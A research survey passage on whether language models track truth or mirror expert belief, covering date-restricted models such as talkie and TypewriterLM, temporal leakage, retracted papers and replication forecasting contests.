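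Starting each model from the previous year's weights saves a lot of computing, but it makes the models in a series less independent. If the 2003 ChronoGPT model happened to answer that a true belief was false, the 2004 model might repeat the mistake because it started from the same weights, and the accident would look like a stable change. The DatedGPT models don't share weights, so a repeated answer from them is better evidence of a stable change. But their first cutoff is 2013, too late for most of the 396 reversals, while ChronoGPT starts early enough to cover all of them.

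He, Lv and colleagues checked ChronoGPT and ChronoBERT for leakage by asking about American presidents. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports that no question-answering version of ChronoGPT named the winner of an election after its cutoff. ChronoBERT did so once, when the 2020 model gave Donald Trump as the winner in 2024. They attribute this to a tendency to name recent or famous presidents. A model could correctly reject a medical belief for equally poor reasons.

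The presidents test might miss leakage of medical verdicts. To teach ChronoGPT to answer questions, He and colleagues used more than 425,000 modern examples and had GPT-4.1 remove any that referred to things from after 1999. That filter works well for words like "TikTok", but an answer can advise against hormone therapy without using any new term. Yan and colleagues reduced this risk by building each year's questions and answers using only words from that year's documents and a short list of connecting words.

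A bigger obstacle is that the models know little. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, including medicine, with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Yan and colleagues report scores of 23% to 25% for all the question-answering models they tested from the ChronoGPT, PIT and DatedGPT families. Small models often struggle with the format, so these scores may understate their knowledge. But on a set of easy school science questions, where the format is less of a problem, the 4-billion-parameter PIT model got 54%, compared with 82% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. If a model can't reliably answer questions on settled science, its failure to anticipate a reversal is almost no evidence of whether it would track truth with more knowledge.

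Kelly and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from scale rather than the date restriction. Larger models did do better, and the team used only one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in its web text source. A much stronger series with recent cutoffs is therefore possible, but it would cost much more.

### Asking a modern model to answer as of a date

Having a capable modern model answer as if it were the year 2000 would be far cheaper, but it has another problem besides the leakage described earlier. "What did doctors in 2000 think about hormones and heart disease?" is a question about history. A truth-tracker and a human-belief simulator should both answer that most doctors thought hormones helped, so the question can't tell them apart. A question that can is whether hormones help, provided the model answers it only from the evidence available in 2000.

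Current models are unreliable even on the historical question. Guan and colleagues took guidelines that had changed once. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new advice, according to the latest guideline "on or before" that year. Correct answers would switch from the old advice to the new in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.64% of cases and went back and forth without a consistent pattern in 78%. No other model did better, though judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only 55 guidelines, so 3.64% would be two cases.

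Fine-tuning a model on old text works better than giving it instructions, at least for style. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used a program to estimate the date of each continuation. The estimates varied widely but peaked in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen 20 examples. After the researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from the period, the estimated dates of its continuations closely matched those of real period text.

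Human readers were harder to fool. The researchers picked subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, a disease that many doctors once blamed on a fungus but that comes from a lack of vitamin B1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 period passages, for less than $30, and showed experts one real passage beside three written by models. The experts chose the real passage as genuine 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time. In some answers, models without fine-tuning wrote that a fact was "not yet known" in 1914. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation of the past may require a model trained on period text from the start.

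Tuning can change more than a model's style. In a 2025 experiment, a model trained on archaic bird names began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. This is a drawback for a test of truth-tracking, because the training rewards the model for answering as people of the period did. If such a model attributes beriberi to a fungus, it may only be imitating the period, and if it attributes the disease to diet, it may be using what it learned about vitamins before the tuning.

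Owain Evans suggests a more thorough method in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. Developers would label every document in the training text with its date, so that users could ask for an answer from any year. One large model could then replace a series of models, and it could learn language and logic from modern text. But for documents labelled 2000, training would reward the model for predicting what people wrote then, including their mistakes, while the same network also learned how those mistakes were discovered. Evans accepts that later knowledge could contaminate the earlier dates and proposes such a model as a complement to true period-restricted ones. To make the period-restricted models cheaper to train, he suggests training a single model in date order and splitting the run at the chosen cutoff. One branch would go over the old text again while the other moved on to newer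 text.

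## Retracted and unreplicated findings

Medical committees revise a limited number of verdicts each year, but research findings fail in every field. Journals retract some, and other scientists repeat some of the studies and get a different result. Each retraction or failed replication has a date, so researchers could ask a model whose training text ends before that date whether the finding is true.

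### What a retraction means

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Journals retract papers for reasons including invented data, honest mistakes, missing ethical approval, plagiarism and publishing the same results twice. For *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) collected 43,261 retracted papers and used language models to classify the 16,663 that came with a notice. The models labeled only 1,540 (9%) as fraud.

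A retracted claim can still be true. A paper retracted for duplicating an earlier one is as accurate as the original, and a study retracted for lacking ethical approval may have measured everything correctly. Even a fabricated experiment can have a correct conclusion, because people who invent data often invent the result they expect.

A published claim isn't necessarily the expert consensus. In 2023 *Nature* published a report of superconductivity near room temperature, which it later retracted. Many physicists doubted the report from the start, partly because the journal had already retracted an earlier paper from the same group. A model that simulated physicists' beliefs would also have rated the claim as doubtful, so the paper is a poor test of whether a model tracks truth or expert consensus.

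A 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease comes closer. It reported that a cluster of amyloid protein impairs memory in rats, and other researchers cited it more than 2,000 times. Some laboratories looked for the cluster and could not find it. Doubts about the paper's images became public in 2022, and *Nature* retracted it in 2024. The training data of a model with a 2021 cutoff could have contained some reason to doubt the claim. But many Alzheimer's researchers who accepted the general theory about amyloid had no firm view on this cluster, so the consensus is hard to identify even here.

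### Whether models know about retractions

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. DeepSeek R1 described 88% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 84% and GPT OSS 82%. A reason often given in the models' answers was that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction.

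The models had learned something about retractions, though. All three correctly identified the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas if they had guessed independently at the same rates, they would have all agreed on fewer than one. Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. Given the full texts, the models wrongly called an article retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. These controls came from eight journals from one publisher, and Thelwall did not match them to the retracted articles by field or fame.

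Some of the false claims came with an invented notice that named a journal and gave detailed reasons. To check if real mistakes in the articles had prompted these claims, Thelwall asked the models whether each article contained clear errors in its methods. Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Because the models reported errors in most papers, such errors probably don't explain why they singled out one paper in a thousand. Their criticism is also a poor test of truth-tracking, because a model that faults 99% of sound papers cannot have a *D* above 0.01, even if it faults every unsound one.

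Asking a model whether a journal retracted a paper tests its memory, and either a truth-tracker or a human-belief simulator could have learned of the notice or missed it. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the model doubted the finding before the retraction. Thelwall's results can't show this because the models' training text includes material written after the notices, which creates the hindsight problem.

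### How withdrawn claims persist

A model may repeat a retracted claim because the claim appears more often in its training text than the retraction notice does. Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, report that papers that fail to replicate circulate through the literature as quickly as papers that replicate. A model that learns from frequency would therefore have little basis for discounting the ones that fail.

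Removing retracted claims from a model after training is difficult. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in the public training text of the OLMo models. They wrote several questions about each claim, kept the questions that OLMo could answer, and divided these into two sets covering the same claims. They then trained the model to stop giving the answers to one set.

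One method cut OLMo's exact answers on the first set from 88% to 45%, but on the second set only from 85% to 78%. The model retained much of its information about the claims, and differently worded questions could elicit it. The forgetting was not entirely superficial, because training on the second set instead lowered scores on the first from 88% to 55%. Another method removed most of Llama 3's answers in both sets but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65% to 51%.

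These questions don't separate memory from belief, since a model can remember what a paper claimed without treating it as true. But the results suggest that researchers can't easily recreate the period before a retraction by making a current model forget the retraction notice. They would also have to remove what the model learned from news coverage and later papers, and a new question might still elicit some of that information.

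### A matched test before the retraction

A sound test would use a model whose training cutoff falls before the retraction notice and the first public accusations. For the Alzheimer's paper, that means before mid-2022. The notice or later studies should show that the finding itself was wrong, and reviews from before the cutoff should show that specialists had accepted it.

Each retracted paper also needs a control paper from the same field, journal and year, with a similar number of citations. Otherwise a model could score well by rating claims from certain journals or subjects as less likely to be true. The control's finding should have been replicated, since a paper may remain unretracted only because nobody checked it.

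Markowitz's data meet some of these requirements. They pair 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 control papers from the same journals and years, and 98% of the pairs also share a topic. Markowitz did not match the papers on citations or check that the controls' findings were true.

A model could partly separate the fraudulent papers in the same data from the genuine ones by writing style alone. Markowitz trained a simple statistical model on how often each paper used various categories of words. On papers it had not seen, it flagged 75% of the fraudulent ones and 32% of the genuine ones. Its *D* was therefore 0.43, close to the truth-tracker's 0.5 in the earlier example, although it used no information about biology. Fraudulent papers contained fewer adjectives, fewer words such as "but" and "without", and more references to the past. Another version, which used individual words and pairs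 of words, was right 76% of the time.

Researchers can remove most of these cues by asking about the finding in their own words, without showing the model the paper. They can also rewrite both papers in a pair in the same style and see whether the model's answers change. If the model's advantage disappears, it was probably relying on style.

### Replication failures

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the result holds up. Failed replications are better than retractions for testing whether a model tracks truth, because they bear on the finding itself and not on the researchers' conduct. Large replication projects can also survey experts in advance about which findings will hold up, so nobody has to reconstruct expert opinion afterwards.

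The largest such project in the social and behavioural sciences is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the most common standard, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The average effect was less than half its original size.

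SCORE collected expert forecasts in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the price of a contract served as an estimate of its probability. In repliCATS, groups discussed each finding before the organisers combined their estimates. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, by Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), shows how such prices can help to select test items. In their own markets, researchers traded on 15 claims from economics, sociology and psychology. Four of the sociology claims ended with similar prices:

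| Claim | Researchers' final price | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|
| 5Kgq | 0.76 | No |
| Vj0p | 0.75 | No |
| dxQp | 0.77 | Yes |
| e227 | 0.83 | Yes |

The first two claims resemble overturned beliefs, and the other two are controls with about the same amount of expert support. A simulator of these researchers should give all four similar probabilities, while a truth-tracker should tend to give the first two lower probabilities.

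Support of 75% is well short of a strong consensus, but a test could still work. If a simulator accepts such claims 75% of the time and a truth-tracker is right about 70% of them, then 14 correct rejections out of 20 are about 7,500 times as likely from the truth-tracker as from the simulator. Only 2 of the 15 claims had a price of at least 0.75 and failed to replicate. At that rate, finding 20 such failures would require about 150 replicated claims with forecasts. That is feasible, since The New York Times (2026) reports that SCORE compared expert forecasts with 132 replications.

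A failed replication doesn't prove that a claim is false. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed 274 effects from SCORE and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Methods that combine the two results and correct for bias in the original study still detected an effect in 59% to 81% of cases. Many of the failures may therefore concern real effects that are smaller than the original studies reported. Test designers can prefer claims that several large replications contradict. They can also ask whether a replication of a given size will find a significant effect, which has a definite answer.

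### Machine and human forecasts

Researchers were trying to predict replication with computers before current chatbots existed. Yang and colleagues trained a model on the text of 96 studies that other teams had tried to replicate, and it predicted the outcomes of further replications about as well as prediction markets did. In *Detecting signal from science*, Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020) extracted published claims that one gene raises or lowers the activity of another, then checked them against a huge automated experiment that had made thousands of genes overactive.

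Belikov and colleagues measured their model's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct claim a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.77 and 0.74 on two sets of claims about the direction of an effect, but only 0.58 and 0.54 at predicting whether there was any consistent effect. Claims held up more often when several independent research communities had studied them, but publication in a leading journal did not predict whether a claim would hold up.

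Yang's team trained a similar text model on 388 replicated studies and applied it to more than 14,000 psychology papers. Later work cast some doubt on such models. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicates in the training data. Removing them did not reduce accuracy, which was 70% in their improved version. But the model's predictions correlated with features of language, such as the number of nouns, that have no obvious bearing on whether a result is true.

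SCORE's own machine systems did worse. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, their developers designed three systems to predict experts' judgements, so the systems were almost by definition simulators of human belief. They matched the spread of those judgements modestly well but could not tell replicable claims from the rest. Experts could to some extent, so the systems evidently failed to copy what made the judgements informative. An automated market that Chakravorti and colleagues tested also failed to distinguish the claims it was given, predicting that all 30 would replicate when only 17 did.

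The Center for Open Science launched the public *Predicting Replicability Challenge* in 2025. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, and received the text of each claim with its effect size and *p*-value where available. The Center had not published the outcomes when teams made their first forecasts, so even an up-to-date model could not have learned them from its training data. None of the ten teams in the first round had a lower average squared error than a forecast of 50% for every claim. All 15 teams in the second round had a lower error than that baseline, with the first set of outcomes available for training.

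*Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* gives the teams' median results, and *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* gives those for SCORE's human forecasters.

| Forecaster | Claims | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets (people) | 37 | 73% | 0.76 |
| repliCATS (people) | 37 | 68% | 0.76 |
| Contest, first round (machines) | 132 | 51% | 0.53 |
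| Contest, second round (machines) | 130 | 63% | 0.66 |

The rows cover different sets of claims, so small differences between rows mean little. The best machines in the second round did as well as or better than earlier forecasts of the same claims, depending on the comparison.

Progress then stalled in the third round, which covered 41 claims about health behaviour. The Center for Open Science found that only 8 of 15 teams beat the constant forecast. Claims that teams rated in their top fifth replicated 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the bottom fifth. The teams could still rank claims by how likely they were to replicate, but many of their probabilities were too high, perhaps because they had trained on rounds in which more claims replicated.

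In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models answer as the participants in 14 behavioural studies, then checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 77%, while GPT-4o reached 67%. The models simulated the participants, not people's beliefs about the finding, so if they predict behaviour well, they can be right about an experiment that every psychologist has misjudged.

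In the other experiment, PsyPost reports, models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for human experts. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the study had reported, so a model could score well by learning which results neuroscientists tend to publish, including results that later fail to replicate.

Overall accuracy can't separate a truth-tracker from a simulator in any of these contests. A perfect simulator of the Replication Markets participants would be right about 73% of the time, more often than the median machine. A better test is whether a model's forecasts add anything to those of experts and to simple cues. Researchers could fit the equation

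log odds of replication = β₀ + β₁*h* + β₂*s* + β₃*m*,

where *h* is the human forecast, *s* is the forecast of a simple program that sees only writing style and sample size, and *m* is the language model's forecast, all expressed as log odds. If β₃ is clearly above zero on new claims, the model has information that the other two lack. The human forecast must be precise, however. If it comes from a handful of traders, a model that simulates the whole profession could improve on it without knowing anything that experts don't.

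### Whether surface cues count as evidence

Sample size deserves different treatment from writing style, because it affects how likely a finding is to be true. Suppose 10% of the hypotheses that scientists test are true, and 5% of tests of false ones produce a significant result by chance. The *power* of a study is its probability of detecting a true effect, which increases with sample size. The probability that a significant finding is true is then

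(0.1 × power) / (0.1 × power + 0.9 × 0.05).

If 10% of tested hypotheses are true and the significance threshold is 0.05, a statistically significant result has a 64% chance of being true in a study with 80% power, but only 31% in one with 20% power. A model that tracks truth should therefore trust small studies less, since they usually have less power. Experts know this too, so a model that relied only on sample size would often agree with them. To test whether a model also understands the subject, researchers should compare claims from studies with similar sample sizes.

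Support from independent groups is also evidence, as it was in genetics, because separate groups are less likely to make the same mistake. This reasoning fails when all the groups share a false assumption.

The case for writing style is weaker. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* found that the wording of 299 studies in psychology and behavioural economics improved predictions of replication even after controlling for many other facts about the papers. One reason style might carry information, Markowitz suggests, is that people describe invented events in less detail than real ones. On that account, the fraud itself causes the shortage of adjectives. But an author could add adjectives without running the experiment, and a model that relied on them would then be wrong.

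A model that uses such cues may reject a claim that experts accept, so it does more than reproduce expert opinion. In the broad sense, it tracks truth wherever the cues do. But this skill may not carry over to an overturned belief such as the permanence of continents. Most defenders of that belief were honest, many had good data, and their writing may not have differed from that of geologists who were right.

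Models can also check the evidence directly. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind published economics papers. Across 4,452 sets of data and code, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may not affect a paper's conclusion, but anyone can confirm it by running the code, whatever the paper's style or reputation.

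## Building a model that knows nothing after a given date

Researchers can test recent replication failures on existing models, but testing a belief as old as the permanence of continents requires a model trained only on text from before the belief was overturned. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model, however it is prompted, to a historian studying the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the world war that followed.

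### Evans's vintage models

In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans describes models that know nothing after a cutoff date, which can be as recent as 2019 or as early as AD 200. Evans wants such models partly to test forecasting methods without waiting for the future. A model with a 2019 cutoff could forecast the course of the pandemic as evidence came in, and researchers could grade its forecasts immediately. They could also test invention, such as by checking whether a model with a 1989 cutoff can come up with the web.

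Evans also sees the past as a source of training examples. Training accurate models requires examples of good judgement, which usually come from human raters or automatic checks. Historical records can supply more, because later events show which predictions and theories were right. Developers could reward a model for disagreeing with the experts of its period when those experts were wrong.

The main obstacles are a shortage of text and the cost of training. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words and cost more than $200 million to train. Much of what is missing from earlier decades is casual writing such as social media, which may matter little for science. But craftsmen and engineers also left much of their practical knowledge unwritten. To get more training text from a small collection, Evans suggests training a weak model on clean text from before 1900, having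 it paraphrase that text many times, and training a better model on the result.

Evans doubts that anyone can remove leakage entirely, because people decide what to preserve based on what later turned out to matter. For instance, if libraries had kept Wegener's book but thrown away his critics' replies, the surviving texts would make continental drift look better supported in 1930 than it was.

### Collecting dated text

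Two of the largest period-restricted models are TypewriterLM, whose training data ends in 1913, and talkie, whose data ends at the close of 1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that they chose 1930 because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. Göttlich's team built the Ranke-4B family, which has several cutoffs. Kocur's *Wieszcz-XIX* (October 2026) added a set of small Polish models.

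| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several, 1913–1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 1918 | 6.7 billion tokens |

Much of the English text comes from Harvard's library. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes 983,004 of its public-domain volumes, which contain 242 billion tokens in many languages. Google began scanning them in 2006. TypewriterLM's developers kept the English volumes from 1700 to 1913 that had good scans, and these make up almost 98% of the model's training text. Scientific papers from the Royal Society of London make up 0.13%, though many of the Harvard books are also about science.

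Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900, according to *A Language Model from 1913*, so a 1913 cutoff doesn't give the model the outlook of a scientist in 1913. If it accepts a belief that specialists had dropped by 1890, it may be reproducing the views of earlier generations. A fair test therefore has to check what the model identifies as the consensus.

### Correcting scanned text

Before 1930 all publishing was on paper, so developers rely on optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text. OCR makes many mistakes on old print. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen".

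Such errors make training much less effective. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 works. With the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR text reached on average only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, across 63 tests. Deleting obvious debris with simple rules raised this to about 70%. Newer OCR systems, which use language models to interpret the image, make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine's team is building its own system for old print.

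Cleaning can also remove evidence. Kocur's program dropped any line of four or more words in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. The deleted lines were about a tenth of the total but held 52% of all the digits, because many came from tables. This is a serious loss for a test of overturned beliefs, because gravity readings, patient counts and other results that contradicted a consensus often appeared in tables, while the experts' opinions appeared in prose that the program kept. TypewriterLM's developers discarded fragments with many symbols, which may have had a similar effect.

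### Later text that slips in

The talkie team published an answer in which the model named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed three of his New Deal laws, two with the wrong year. A well-read observer in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but could not have guessed the names of the laws. Levine and colleagues had used a program to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

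Wrong dates are a common reason that later knowledge gets into the training data. TypewriterLM's developers found that library catalogues often date all of a journal's volumes by the year the journal began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 was treated as nineteenth-century text. The model then gave 1918 as the year of the founding. An early version also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because it was trained on later volumes of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

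An old work can also contain newer text, such as an editor's introduction, a footnote or a library stamp. TypewriterLM's developers wrote rules to remove catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details. But these rules can miss an editor's note that a theory "has since been confirmed", because it contains none of those details.

Kocur checked where nearly 4,000 scans had come from and found 13 in lending collections of modern editions. The date field in the archive's catalogue had flagged none of them. Searching for modern words and dates wrongly flags some genuine period text. For example, a 1914 newspaper mentions someone called Stalin, a 1908 loan agreement runs until 1968, and the OCR software misread 1289 as 1989 in an old encyclopedia. After all the filtering, 0.04% to 0.38% of Kocur's corpus was still later text from a library of literary works, much of it in modern translations.

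### The tokenizer and pre-training

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. A tokenizer built from modern text might have a single token for "television", which would give the model evidence that this string of letters is important. TypewriterLM's developers avoided this by building a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from the historical text alone.

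Pre-training then works as it does for a modern model, but with much less text. Kocur cites a common guideline that a fixed computing budget produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter, which talkie meets exactly. TypewriterLM has only about 7.5 distinct tokens per parameter, so its developers trained it on the collection 2.59 times, for a total of about 140 billion tokens. Repeated text helps less than new text and gives the network more chances to memorise any leaked passage.

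Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They planned an intermediate model at the level of GPT-3 for the summer of 2026 but had not released it by early December.

Small models are cheap. Kocur's whole series cost about $104 to train, and *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby model that cost about $80, with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff.

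### Teaching it to answer questions

Using ordinary examples to train a base model to answer questions would bring in modern knowledge and manners. TypewriterLM's developers therefore took every answer from a historical passage. A program rejected any answer containing a word that was neither in the passage nor on a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".

Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked the questions for knowledge from after the cutoff date. The developers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions itself, which produced 287,860 more question-answer pairs. A modern model still influenced the selection, because it judged which pairs were good enough to keep.

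The talkie team first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old books that convert easily into that format. It then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's replies, and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues concede that this makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. After training, a smaller version tended to answer in lists, like a web article.

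Fine-tuning with a modern model as the judge is a particular risk for a test of truth-tracking because it can leak later knowledge. On a geology question, the judge may give a higher rating to an answer that says continents move, even if it is instructed to rate only helpfulness. The model then learns this from the reward, so searching the old training text won't reveal the leak. Base models avoid this risk because they aren't trained on a judge's ratings.

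### Measuring surprise

To check a cutoff, researchers can measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events. The model reads a description one token at a time and gives each token a probability. If the description has *n* tokens and is *B* bytes long (roughly one byte per letter), its surprisingness is

bits per byte = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / (*B* × ln 2),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token given everything before it. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total to bits, and dividing by *B* makes short and long descriptions comparable. A well-known event gets high probabilities and therefore a low score.

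TypewriterLM's developers tested how well models predict descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia, dated between 1700 and 2025. Their base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. For a 100-byte description, that difference makes the later one about 100 billion times less probable. talkie's average rose from 1.14 to 1.61. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the same decades, so the later descriptions aren't just harder to predict. The rise in the other two models therefore suggests that most later events are missing from their training text.

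Kocur ran a similar check on single words. In matched sentences, the largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words that entered Polish after 1918 than on period words, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

Average surprise can miss individual leaks. talkie's surprise rises clearly after 1930, yet the model contains information about the United Nations. TypewriterLM's developers therefore also asked models to explain 1,744 of the events. A strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while a looser one required only the detail.

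| Model after question-answering training | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, loose | Later events, strict | Later events, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

TypewriterLM's low recall of later events is weaker evidence against leakage than it appears, because the model also fails to recall most events that its training text probably covers. If models recall leaked events as easily as earlier ones, dividing the loose rate for later events by the loose rate for earlier events suggests that about 3% of later events leaked into TypewriterLM and 2% into talkie. These estimates are rough because each rests on fewer than ten events and some answers may be lucky guesses.

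Before its question-answering training, talkie recalled only 2.9% of events that predate its cutoff under the strict standard. A base model may therefore contain much more information than its answers show, including information from after the cutoff.

### The gap in ability

Scores on ordinary tests show how far these models are behind modern ones. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and in HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing gets about 25% on each.

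| Base model | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (7.24 billion parameters) | 43% | 28% | 36% |
| talkie (13 billion) | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2019 (1.55 billion) | 51% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 (4 billion) | 77% | 52% | 66% |

Part of the gap in scores between models trained on old text and modern models comes from the tests. When TypewriterLM's developers rewrote about 2,000 HellaSwag questions in old-fashioned English, their model's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues trained a model on modern web text with the same design as talkie and the same amount of computing. talkie scored lower on average, but removing questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic, and the team suspects that bad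 scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap.

TypewriterLM barely beats guessing on the harder science questions, so, like the small models with yearly cutoffs, it may be too weak for its failures to be informative. talkie is a better candidate. Some evidence suggests that models trained only on old text can do tasks that text doesn't cover. After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, a model trained on pre-1931 text wrote a decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoder to a minus sign. All its other correct programs were similarly simple.

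### Why a small leak matters more here

Even a small leak of text from after the cutoff date can distort a test of overturned beliefs, because the test may have only 20 items and a single leaked sentence can reveal the answer to one of them. Small leaks matter less in other uses. In a test with thousands of ordinary questions, a leak that affects one in a thousand barely changes the average, and a historian who uses talkie to study the manners of the 1920s can ignore a few stray pages from 1950.

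Talkie's training text could contain many such sentences. If 0.04% of it were from after 1930, the lowest figure for Kocur's corpus, that would be about 100 million tokens, or some 400 volumes of the average size in Harvard's collection. A network may learn little from a sentence it is trained on once, especially if thousands of others contradict it, but one geology textbook from 1970 would repeat the modern answer on many pages.

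Leakage also has the largest effect on exactly the questions that such a test uses. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull towards the truth. If a model without the leak would give the true answer a probability *h*, the leak changes this to

(1 − *w*)*h* + *w*,

where *w* runs from 0 for no leak to 1 for complete memorisation. The squared error of the forecast falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). A leak of half strength removes 75% of the error, and one with *w* = 0.3 removes 51%. The reduction is large only if there was a large error to begin with, so leakage helps most on outcomes that surprised people.

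Suppose talkie would give continental drift a probability of 10% without a leak. A leak with *w* = 0.5 raises this to 55%, so the model now rejects the experts' view. For an upheld belief that would otherwise get 90%, the same leak raises the probability to 95% and doesn't change the verdict. The measure *D*, the difference between the rejection rates for overturned and upheld beliefs, therefore goes up. Controls can detect a model that rejects expert views indiscriminately, but not this effect of leakage. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaks push towards the truth, which a garbled or mistaken passage might not do, but the argument explains why an average leakage rate is the wrong thing to check.

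### Checking each item

Developers who keep a searchable copy of their training text can search it for the answer to each item. For continental drift, they would search for later terms such as "plate tectonics" and "sea-floor spreading", and for "Wegener" and "land bridge", because an editor could give away the answer without using a later term. The search should allow for scanning errors. A person would then read each passage and date it from the volume itself, not from the catalogue.

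In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for statements and minutes of the US central bank. They found that these stopped on 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. They also tested a popular shortcut, which uses a model's word probabilities to infer whether the model was trained on a document. The scores mainly reflected the document's period and type. Among documents of the same year and type, one such score did not separate those in the training text from those missing from it.

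Follow-up questions can separate inference from memory. A model that tracks truth might infer from evidence available in 1930 that the Atlantic floor is young, but it could not infer the names of the scientists who later dated it. Similarly, it might predict that Roosevelt would become president, but it could not name the laws he would sign. If the model names the scientists, researchers should drop the item, even if its argument for continental drift seems to rest on evidence from the time. Failing to name them does not prove that the model inferred the answer, since it can learn a conclusion from later text without retaining the source.

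Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Models with cutoffs too early to cover most of the answers reached an AUC as high as 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, because their general expectations happened to fit some periods better than others. A similar effect could lead a model to favour continental drift. As a further comparison, researchers can put each item to models with cutoffs before Wegener's proposal. If those models also favour drift, the wording of the question may be responsible.

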